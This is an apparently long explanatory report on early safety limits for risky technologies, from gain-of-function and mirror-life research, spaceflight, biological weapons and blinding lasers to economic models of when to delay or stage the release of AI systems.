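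The first of these rules came in March 2012, when the government ordered its agencies to review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. It intended the pause to last until it had a better way to assess such experiments. In December 2017, six years after the ferret experiments, the NIH lifted the pause, and the health department adopted a framework under which a panel would review any project likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before the department funded it.

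In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy to replace these arrangements. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that called for ending federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. They missed the deadline. In September 2025 the magazine Reason (2025) found indications that the NIH was still funding risky virus research, although the agency had issued notices about suspending or ending it.

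The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 28 July 2026, nearly 11 months late. It states that some experiments should never take place anywhere. It bars federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States and, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports, for certain kinds of research abroad. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways, which Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists. They include making an agent more transmissible, helping it defeat vaccines and recreating an extinct one. Other projects that might make an agent more harmful now require independent assessment,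 according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

Cobb explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) that earlier rules relied on a list of pathogens, whereas the new policy considers the possible consequences of the research. A university can check a list in minutes, but a list misses any pathogen that nobody thought to include. A rule based on consequences covers more, but someone has to predict an experiment's results in advance. The government has changed its policy several times in 15 years, partly because experience during that time did little to settle the dispute. An escape that caused a pandemic would show that the critics were right, but only after unacceptable harm, and years without one are weak evidence of safety when each year's risk is small.

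So far, the burden has fallen on researchers whose projects stopped and on universities that prepared for a policy that never took effect. The public has been exposed to the risk of an accident without having agreed to it. The White House can change the rules without Congress, which makes them formally easy to revise but also means that no version has been secure. The main prohibition works through federal funding, so it has less influence over research funded by others.

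### The learning period in human spaceflight

The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 made the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responsible for private spacecraft that carry people, but barred it for eight years from writing most rules to protect those on board. Congress chose to let the young industry gain experience first, under a lighter regulatory burden. This "learning period" was due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently to 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026). Congress moved the expiry date three times in 2024, from March to May, then to January 2025, and finally to 2028.

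During the learning period, the FAA still licenses launches to protect people on the ground, sets medical and training requirements for crew, and can restrict a design feature or practice that has caused or nearly caused a serious injury. It also makes companies warn everyone on board of the risks in writing. The people who bear most of the risk have therefore agreed to it, unlike people who live near a reactor or a virus laboratory, although a passenger can't judge a rocket's safety as an engineer could.

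No tourist or government astronaut had died on a commercial spaceflight by November 2026. But in 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke apart on a test flight after the co-pilot unlocked its movable tail too early. One pilot died and the other was injured. Federal investigators faulted the builder for failing to protect the vehicle against a single human error, a hazard engineers in other industries already knew to look for.

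This record is too short to show that the flights are safe. GAO counted 38 American commercial space operations with people aboard from 2018 to 2023, including only one in 2019 and one in 2020. Even if each had independently carried a 7.6 per cent chance of a fatal accident, all 38 would have passed without a death about one time in 20. By the same arithmetic, 3,000 flights without a death would rule out only risks above about one in 1,000 per flight, and showing that the flights were nearly as safe as an airliner's would take millions.

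Supporters of the learning period expect the number of flights to grow from tens to thousands, with designs improving along the way. The Alliance for Space Development's *Learning Period and Informed Consent* compares the period to the early days of aviation, when pilots and builders improved their aircraft quickly before there were rules. It argues that regulators should ban practices that have proved unsafe, not those that officials merely imagine to be. This approach works best when flights are frequent and each accident harms few people, but it requires someone to be harmed, or nearly harmed, before regulators can ban a practice.

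The learning period was also supposed to give companies time to agree on voluntary standards, but they have made slow progress. FAA officials told Congress in 2019 that neither the agency nor the industry was ready for a new safety framework, and in 2023 that both were. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that carried out an independent review, agreed in 2023 that the learning period should end. An industry committee disagreed in April 2025, finding no urgent need for new rules while the industry was still at an early stage. The FAA has drawn up indicators of readiness but admits they have no measurable thresholds. Without thresholds, both sides can keep citing the same record, and Congress has no agreed point at which to stop extending the period.

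The FAA estimated in 2024 that, without another extension, its first rules would take effect around April 2028. If they take about as long after the current expiry date, they would take effect in 2031 or later, some 27 years after the original act. A fatal accident could bring them sooner, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it could also push Congress and the FAA to rush them, whether or not either was ready.

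### Could the rules have come earlier?

These three cases are well documented because people fought over them, so they are a poor guide to how often late requirements lead to harm. Few historians write about a product that came out before its safety requirements and hurt nobody. Even within nuclear power, people remember Three Mile Island better than Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts, which received its licence in 1960 without protest and ran until its closure in 1992. By 1985 American reactors had operated for a combined 870 years, with one accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. If every reactor had met the limit the NRC once proposed, of one large core melt in 10,000 years of operation, the chance of at least one in that time would still have been about 8 per cent. The accident therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the early reactors did not meet the limit.

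Memory of past cases can also understate the harm. A meltdown makes news at once, but a technology that slightly raises the rate of a common disease may never be blamed for it.

Defenders of late rules argue that nobody could have written good ones earlier, and the early history of nuclear power supports them. In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, but the Atomic Energy Commission conceded that nobody knew exactly how likely such an accident was. A detailed standard written then might have committed the industry to a poor design. The industry also learned some lessons, such as how operators behave when their instruments give misleading readings, mainly by running real plants.

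The argument is much weaker for emergency cooling after 1967. By then the AEC knew which system it depended on and how little anyone had tested it. The results that forced it to act came from a nine-inch model with an electric heater, not from a working power station. Researchers could have run such tests before utilities ordered dozens of large reactors. They ran them late partly because the AEC was spending its money and attention on other projects.

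In pathogen research, a committee of the US National Research Council identified the danger seven years before the ferret experiments. In 2004 it recommended that experts review seven kinds of experiment, including any that would make a pathogen more transmissible or change which species it could infect. Several of these categories resemble those in the 2026 policy. The government still lacked agreement on whether the knowledge from such experiments was worth the risk, and on who should decide.

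A regulator that cannot yet write a full standard can still set a temporary limit. The AEC could have refused permits for reactors above a certain size until researchers had tested the emergency cooling. It could have done this without estimating how likely an accident was. But demand for electricity was doubling about every ten years, and utilities would probably have burned more coal while they waited. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee estimated that a coal plant's pollution caused between 10 and 200 deaths for every ten billion kilowatt-hours, which is a little more than a 1,000-megawatt plant can generate in a year.

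## What happened where limits were set first?

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists set a temporary limit on their own research. Over the previous two years, researchers in California had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape, settle in people and give them cancer.

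### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other gave them DNA from animal viruses. Some of the signatories had invented the technique for adding this DNA to bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied with the request.

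About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February to decide how the work could resume. They disagreed about how dangerous it was, though few thought it entirely safe. They settled on the principle that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature called for minimal containment, while work with DNA from mammals and birds called for a more secure laboratory and weakened bacteria. Participants asked researchers to keep postponing a few experiments, such as copying the genes of highly dangerous pathogens.

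The NIH issued detailed guidelines in June 1976, modeled on the Asilomar recommendations, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. The guidelines defined four levels of laboratory, from an ordinary bench to sealed cabinets behind airlocks. They also required that no more than one in 100 million weakened bacteria be able to maintain a copied piece of DNA under conditions imitating the outside world. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, developed a strain that met this requirement. It needed nutrients rarely found outside a laboratory, and bile killed it.

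Berg and colleagues had thought further research might show many of the hazards to be less serious or less likely than they feared, and it did. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH researchers then gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, by mouth and by injection, and the mice did not become infected. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed its approval.

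Critics disagree about the lesson of this episode, and some think the scientists frightened the public over nothing. The essay *Mirror Life* recounts an argument that imagined disasters, from recombinant DNA to genetically modified crops, repeatedly led to calls for bans but never happened, while the technologies brought benefits. Decades of work under lighter rules support the claim that the original hazards were overestimated, so the pause probably prevented little harm. But nobody had this evidence in 1974, and the general pause lasted only seven months, although some experiments had to wait longer for suitable bacteria.

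Other critics say the scientists kept the agenda too narrow. The organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety, which made agreement easier but left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. Few participants came from outside science. The public soon demanded a say, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months, until a panel of residents recommended allowing them.

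Biologists were eager to use recombinant DNA, and companies were selling insulin made with it by 1982. The case therefore shows that researchers will briefly hold back from using something valuable. It is weaker evidence that they would hold back for longer, since the rules gave almost everyone a way to go ahead.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments had already negotiated a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, covering the deliberate misuse that the Asilomar organisers left out. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in March 1975, a month after the conference. Japan had used biological weapons in China during the Second World War, and several governments had since developed them, but no country had made them a regular part of warfare.

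The United States had ended its own offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. President Nixon's advisers considered the weapons unreliable and of little use to a country that had nuclear ones, and they worried that biological weapons might give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose, it also covers agents invented after 1972. This also makes violations hard to recognise, since a factory can use the same tanks to grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. The negotiators did not include inspections in the treaty. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

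The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian drug and vaccine business. At its height, the wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on smallpox, plague and anthrax, and used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, a result that Berg's letter had warned about.

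In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The Soviet violation shows that governments can agree on a rule early and still fail to control the capability. Outsiders could have checked a ban on MIRV by watching missile tests, but they can see very little when someone grows bacteria in a closed building. Governments later spent six years negotiating an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss real violations and might expose the secrets of drug companies and defensive laboratories.

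The Biological Weapons Convention may have discouraged other countries from starting weapons programmes, but we can't tell from its record how many of them wanted biological weapons. The Soviet government did want them, and it ignored the ban for almost two decades.

### Blinding laser weapons

A laser too weak to burn skin can blind a person, because the eye focuses the beam on the retina. By the early 1990s armies routinely used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The United States was developing portable lasers that could damage enemy sensors and eyes, and in 1995 a Chinese company was advertising one. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned to ban these weapons before armies bought them in large numbers.

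The United States still opposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in January 1995. According to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, Michael Matheson of the State Department said that the difficulties for legitimate battlefield lasers would outweigh any humanitarian benefit. Nine months later, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a ban.

States reached agreement by drafting a ban that affected almost nothing armies already used. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. It still allows states to develop and own such lasers, and to use lasers against cameras or gunsights. For other military lasers, it requires only that armies take feasible precautions against blinding people, such as training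 their soldiers. As the Federation of American Scientists notes, the protocol expressly recognises that lasers may blind people accidentally.

The narrow wording leaves a gap. A laser that is safe for eyes a mile away may blind someone closer, so a soldier can cause the prohibited injury with a permitted device. Only a ban on every combat laser that could injure an eye would have closed the gap completely. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, the negotiators thought such a ban was militarily unrealistic and undesirable even on humanitarian grounds. Armies use lasers to aim weapons more accurately, which can spare bystanders.

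Physics Today's *Laser blinding weapons in Iraq* (2006) reported that the agreement had no means of enforcement and had not stopped the US military from developing blinding lasers. Still, no army is known to have used them on a large scale. Signing a treaty without inspections does not reliably produce such restraint, as the Soviet biological weapons programme shows. A more likely explanation is that armies had little need for blinding lasers. They had many other ways to disable soldiers, including lasers that dazzle temporarily, and they knew an enemy could blind their own troops just as easily.

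The timing probably helped too. The Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people in September 1995, when its own projects were still small. MIRV was much harder to give up because the armed services had already built their missile forces around it.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses only one form of each, building proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed units. A mirror organism would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and existing life could not evolve into one because it would have to reverse all of its molecules at once.

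In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should try to create mirror life. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, focuses on bacteria, which would probably be the easiest mirror organisms to build. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and experiments show that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply unchecked after entering the body through a small wound. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it.

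A mirror bacterium could not use many of the nutrients that natural bacteria eat, which would limit its growth. But some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, and *E. coli* can grow well on those alone. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

They also considered making the organism depend on a nutrient that it cannot find in nature, as Curtiss had done with his bacteria, but concluded that this safeguard would not be enough. Once a contained mirror bacterium existed, someone could remove the safeguard fairly easily, and others could copy the method of building it. At Asilomar, scientists had chosen a level of containment for each level of risk. Adamala and colleagues instead recommended that nobody create a mirror organism, however well contained,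 unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

Adamala and colleagues' proposal leaves most related research alone. It would prohibit only the last steps towards a mirror organism, such as making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Chemists can already make individual mirror molecules, which last longer in the body because enzymes can't easily break them down. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* gives the example of etelcalcetide, which is given to dialysis patients and is made almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Mirror bacteria might one day manufacture such molecules, but they aren't needed to make them.

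Several of the scientists behind the warning had to give up their own hopes of creating mirror bacteria. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a project that aimed to build mirror cells, and that Chinese and European funders supported related work. In an article published by Think Global Health, scientists involved in the warning said they knew of nobody still pursuing mirror bacteria. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers meeting at Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

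Several American funders, including Renaissance Philanthropy in November 2025, have since said they will not pay for such work. Britain's public research funder only added mirror biology to its list of topics with potential for misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, proposed a global forum to agree on "red lines", meaning steps that nobody should take, well before anyone could create a mirror organism.

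The strongest restriction so far came in July 2026, when the U.S. Government barred federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms, which it classed as dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy does not ban purely computational design, and stopping privately funded experiments would require further legislation. No binding international ban exists. Scientists met in Singapore in September 2026 to draft recommendations, which they plan to publish within months, according to Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026). George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the original warning, suggested screening orders for synthetic DNA and penalties that could include prison.

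Some scientists question the warning. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that mirror bacteria would compete and survive poorly. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, considers mirror organisms far beyond present science. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that he and others have argued that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' account of a September 2025 workshop, also records wide disagreement about the threat and a lack of evidence for assessing it.

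Researchers can settle part of this dispute without making a mirror organism, by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules and seeing whether the cells respond. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has called for this experiment. Such tests could justify loosening the limits, as the mouse experiments did for recombinant DNA, but they could not show how a whole mirror bacterium would fare in soil or in the sea. The best evidence that mirror bacteria are harmless would come from releasing one, which nobody could do safely.

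Deciding where research should stop is the harder practical problem. Much of the debate concerns the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome would make useful mirror proteins cheaper to produce, but it would also bring researchers closer to making a mirror cell. At the workshop, Ellington suggested that making a mirror ribosome might be a red line, despite his doubts about the danger. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if researchers never put it into a living organism or a synthetic cell.

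This choice may become urgent sooner than expected. In 2024 Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was probably at least a decade away. In July 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, an assembly of non-living chemicals that can copy its own genome, grow and divide for a few generations. SpudCell is neither a mirror cell nor fully alive, but one likely route to mirror bacteria starts with learning to build an ordinary cell from scratch.

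### When an early limit is likely to hold

Research on recombinant DNA and on mirror life each began with a small community of specialists who relied on a few public funders. Berg's letter could reach nearly everyone able to do the experiments, and the NIH could enforce the later guidelines by withholding grants, without inspecting every laboratory. Such limits weaken as equipment gets cheaper and more people learn the methods, which makes the proposals to screen DNA orders more important.

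People also agree on a limit more easily when they can recognise what it forbids. "Do not build a mirror bacterium" is clear, and an order for a mirror genome would be unusual. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), a report from a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation, quotes its adviser Gérard Escher arguing for such narrow red lines over sweeping frameworks. The broader biological weapons ban covers more future dangers, but an inspector would have to establish what someone intended to do with ordinary equipment. The laser ban also depends partly on intention, since it applies only to weapons designed to blind.

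People lose less by obeying a limit when they have a substitute for what it prohibits. Chemists can make mirror-image drugs without creating mirror bacteria, and armies can use lasers to dazzle enemy soldiers without blinding them. But substitutes don't guarantee restraint, since the Soviet Union built biological weapons even though it had thousands of nuclear weapons.

Opponents of a limit have less reason to fight it if they expect it to loosen when the danger proves small. The NIH could revise its guidelines within a few years because they were grant conditions. Treaties are much harder to change, which protects them from a government that loses interest but also makes a mistaken rule last longer. The proposed ban on mirror life includes an exception for new evidence, though nobody has defined how much evidence would be enough.

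None of these cases shows an early rule doing more than briefly delaying an actor that badly wanted a technology. Biologists wanted recombinant DNA and soon got it, while most governments had little use for biological weapons or blinding lasers. Early limits can still be useful, because demand can grow once people have invested in a technology. Participants at the Singapore meeting noted that no economic or strategic interests were yet lobbying for mirror life. A ban adopted now would face little opposition and could discourage investment that would later create it.

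The refusal to build mirror bacteria has not faced a serious test, because nobody yet knows how to make them. That test would come if mirror bacteria could produce a valuable drug far more cheaply than chemists can. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute and one of the scientists behind the 2024 warning, said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that he could imagine a drug company promising to build mirror life and keep it safely contained.

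## When is it better to wait, according to formal models?

In 1974, the year Berg and his colleagues asked biologists to postpone their experiments, economists published two papers on when a delay is worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects that damage the environment. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, the planner can build now or later, but cannot restore the land afterwards and does not yet know how much people will come to value it.

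Cost-benefit analysts usually replaced a project's uncertain future value with its average, and approved the project if the average gain was positive. Henry proved that planners who do this take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. They ignore the chance that they will learn something useful, and new information can change their decision only if they have not built yet. Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value, or option value.

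### A two-period example

Suppose a developer has a technology that is benign with probability 0.8. A benign technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. A harmful one yields no benefit, and releasing it in either period does irreversible damage of 100. The developer values both periods equally.

| Choice | Result if benign | Result if harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | −100 | −4 |
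| Wait, and the truth emerges | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait, and nothing emerges | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run a trial that can be withdrawn | 20 | −20 | 12 |

Releasing now is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100, or −4. Waiting sacrifices the first period's benefit. If the developer learns during that period whether the technology is benign, it releases only a benign one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8. If it learns nothing, releasing in the second period would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12, so the best choice is never to release, which is worth 0. The option value is therefore 8, the difference between waiting with and without learning the truth.

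The last row assumes that the developer can release the technology to everyone, discover any harm during the first period and withdraw the technology in time to limit the damage to 20. Releasing is then worth 12, more than waiting, because people benefit from a benign technology in both periods. The odds of harm are the same in all four rows, so the better choice depends on whether the developer learns anything by waiting and whether it can undo a release.

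Waiting can be better even when immediate release has a positive expected value. If the chance of harm were 12.5 per cent, releasing now would be worth 5 on average, but waiting to learn whether the technology is harmful would be worth 8.75. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, distinguishes two tests. The conventional test compares going ahead now with never going ahead, while the stricter one compares it with waiting and then choosing.

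Waiting seldom reveals for certain whether a technology is harmful. Suppose tests never flag a benign technology as harmful but sometimes miss a harmful one. At the original odds, waiting is worth 6 if tests catch 90 per cent of harmful technologies. It is worth nothing if they catch only 60 per cent, because the expected damage from those they miss equals the expected benefit of the benign ones. However long it lasts, a pause has option value here only if tests catch more than 60 per cent of harmful technologies.

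Fisher (1997) made the same point about the 1974 model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker expects to learn by waiting. He also argued that this option value was equivalent to the one Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck described for business investments. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* disputes his proof and distinguishes a second benefit of postponement, which exists even without uncertainty. For example, a developer who knows that a safeguard will be much cheaper next year may gain by waiting without learning anything new.

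The argument for caution has exceptions when people choose how much to invest, because a chance to learn can then make the irreversible step more attractive. It never does so in an all-or-nothing choice like the one above. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised. That case fails when people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary from one period to the next.

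Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD gives climate policy as an example. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it could not recover, but allows warming it may be unable to reverse. A company that holds back a tool for finding software flaws likewise cannot undo the attacks the tool would have prevented. Option value is also not always large. A study of Costa Rican forests found that it justified some extra conservation, but much less than ordinary considerations did, such as the forests' value to the rest of the world.

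### Learning that comes with time

The example treats release as a single step, but industries adopt a general-purpose technology gradually, one after another. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled how quickly industries should adopt such a technology. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster, such as generative AI. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to the technology's power.

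Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the risk as time passes without a disaster. They start with a 20 per cent chance that one will ever happen, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent.

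A sector should switch to a new technology when its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss, which depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the sector is to be stuck with the technology, and how much damage would then follow. The least dangerous sectors should therefore switch first. Adoption starts slowly and typically speeds up once people are fairly sure no disaster is coming.

In one numerical example, the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, half the sectors using the new one cannot switch back after a disaster, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. The optimal time to full adoption is about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

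There are two reasons to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. First, it also becomes more damaging every year, so a sector that cannot abandon it loses more. Second, delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. At the 4 per cent discount rate in the example, postponing all of the technology's output by ten years reduces its present value by about 13 per cent if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, but by only 2 per cent if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

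The result holds only when damages are large. When the damage in a sector would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster improvement is a reason for that sector to adopt sooner. Even with large damages, the first sectors should adopt the faster-improving technology earlier, after about nine years instead of 18 in the example, and the rest should then follow more slowly.

Private firms adopt the technology too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would then be among the first to use the technology. A uniform tax would slow all the firms down without changing the order in which they adopt.

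Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors where the technology could do little damage may adopt it freely, while the others must wait until a set date. They prove that, in their model, some rule of this kind always does better than leaving firms alone. Such a rule amounts to defining permitted uses before wide release. The regulator has to know roughly which sectors could do the most damage, but not whether a disaster will happen.

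The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain their inputs are. Their assumption about learning matters even more. In the model, a year without a disaster is equally reassuring whether every sector uses the technology or none does. That would make little sense for private spaceflight, where a year without an accident is no evidence of safety if nobody flew. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also accept that experimenting in a few sectors may be worthwhile if early use teaches people something.

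### Learning that comes only from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) compares learning without adoption, which he calls "lab learning", with learning by doing. In his two-period model of learning by doing, the more widely people use a harmful technology, the more likely they are to discover its harm. The harm has a 50 per cent chance of coming to light if half the economy adopts the technology in the first period, and is certain to come to light if everyone does.

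Suppose full adoption of a technology brings a benefit of 10 per period, and there is a 35 per cent chance that it also causes damage of 30 per period. One period of use is then worth −0.5 on average, so a planner who could never learn more would refuse the technology. If people can stop using it, the planner should instead release it to everyone immediately. The planner accepts an expected loss of 0.5 in the first period, learns whether the technology causes the damage, and continues only if it does not, for an expected gain of 6.5 in the second period.

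If nobody can stop using the technology, full adoption loses 1 on average over the two periods. But the planner can still gain 1 on average by starting with half the economy and expanding only if no harm appears. Starting smaller gives the planner a chance to discover any harm before everyone is committed.

Gans compares each planner with one who cannot learn. An optimist here is a planner who already expects the benefits to outweigh the harm.

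| How people discover harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists faster |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, no change for pessimists |

Learning by doing can justify early release even if a planner expects harm at first, though a sufficiently pessimistic planner should still refuse to release the technology. Gans thinks learning in the lab works well for products such as drugs, but less well when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. For example, a laboratory test of a chatbot may not show what happens to students' motivation once all their classmates use it.

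People in the model can stop using the technology, but they cannot recover what they lost in the first period. If the damage were 1,000 instead of 30, immediate adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below about 2 per cent. The case for early release is therefore much stronger for harms such as minor fraud than for an engineered pandemic. The case also depends on the harm showing up soon and people recognising its cause. If a harm takes 20 years to appear, the planner gets no early warning, however many people use the technology.

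*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a limited trial, a step between laboratory testing and full release. A developer can first release a system to some of its potential users, and a trial with more users is more likely to teach the developer something. In the model, developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot observe exactly what they believe. This makes it hard to set a tax that would lead them to test enough.

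Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage rule. The regulator either allows immediate release or requires a trial, and after a trial it decides whether the developer may release the system widely or must withdraw it. The regulator can apply this rule without knowing how optimistic the developer is. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of such a trial. A small trial limits the damage if, as their model assumes, the damage grows with the number of users, but it offers less protection when one user could cause a catastrophe.

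Developers can also learn by studying a model they have not released, and some of that research may work better on stronger models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a developer should pause development to do this research. Pausing early makes more of the remaining development safer. If the developer pauses later, researchers may learn more from a stronger model, and their findings have less time to go out of date. But the developer has run greater risks by then, and holding the stronger model during the pause may be more dangerous.

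If researchers learn at a constant rate and their findings stay useful, an early pause is best. Postponing it is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would have lost their value. Even then, the extra danger may outweigh the gain. The formal model therefore gives limited support to the argument that developers need a dangerous capability before they can learn to control it.

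### Withholding a model from people who have alternatives

A planner in these economic models decides whether people have a technology at all, but a company that withholds an AI model delays only the people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. Daniel Commey bases his model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* on this difference. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may steal a model's weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent. Defenders with few resources, such as a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains software, often lack these options.

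Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at an average rate of λ_S per year, and defenders at a rate of λ_D. His illustrative values are 0.95 for λ_S and 0.70 for λ_D, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. Restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do (λ_S > λ_D).

That condition alone does not justify release. At the same rates, adversaries have a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute after a year, and defenders have a 50 per cent chance. Immediate release therefore helps defenders more if the model is equally useful to both groups, but it can help adversaries more if the model is much more useful for attack. Release also helps opportunistic attackers, who would not have looked for a substitute. But withholding the model achieves nothing against a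 state that already has an equivalent, and it may deprive defenders of a tool.

A developer might try to help defenders first by giving selected organisations early access and releasing the model publicly later. This works only if those organisations put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If they deploy protection at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, Commey's formula for the chance of success is:

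μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

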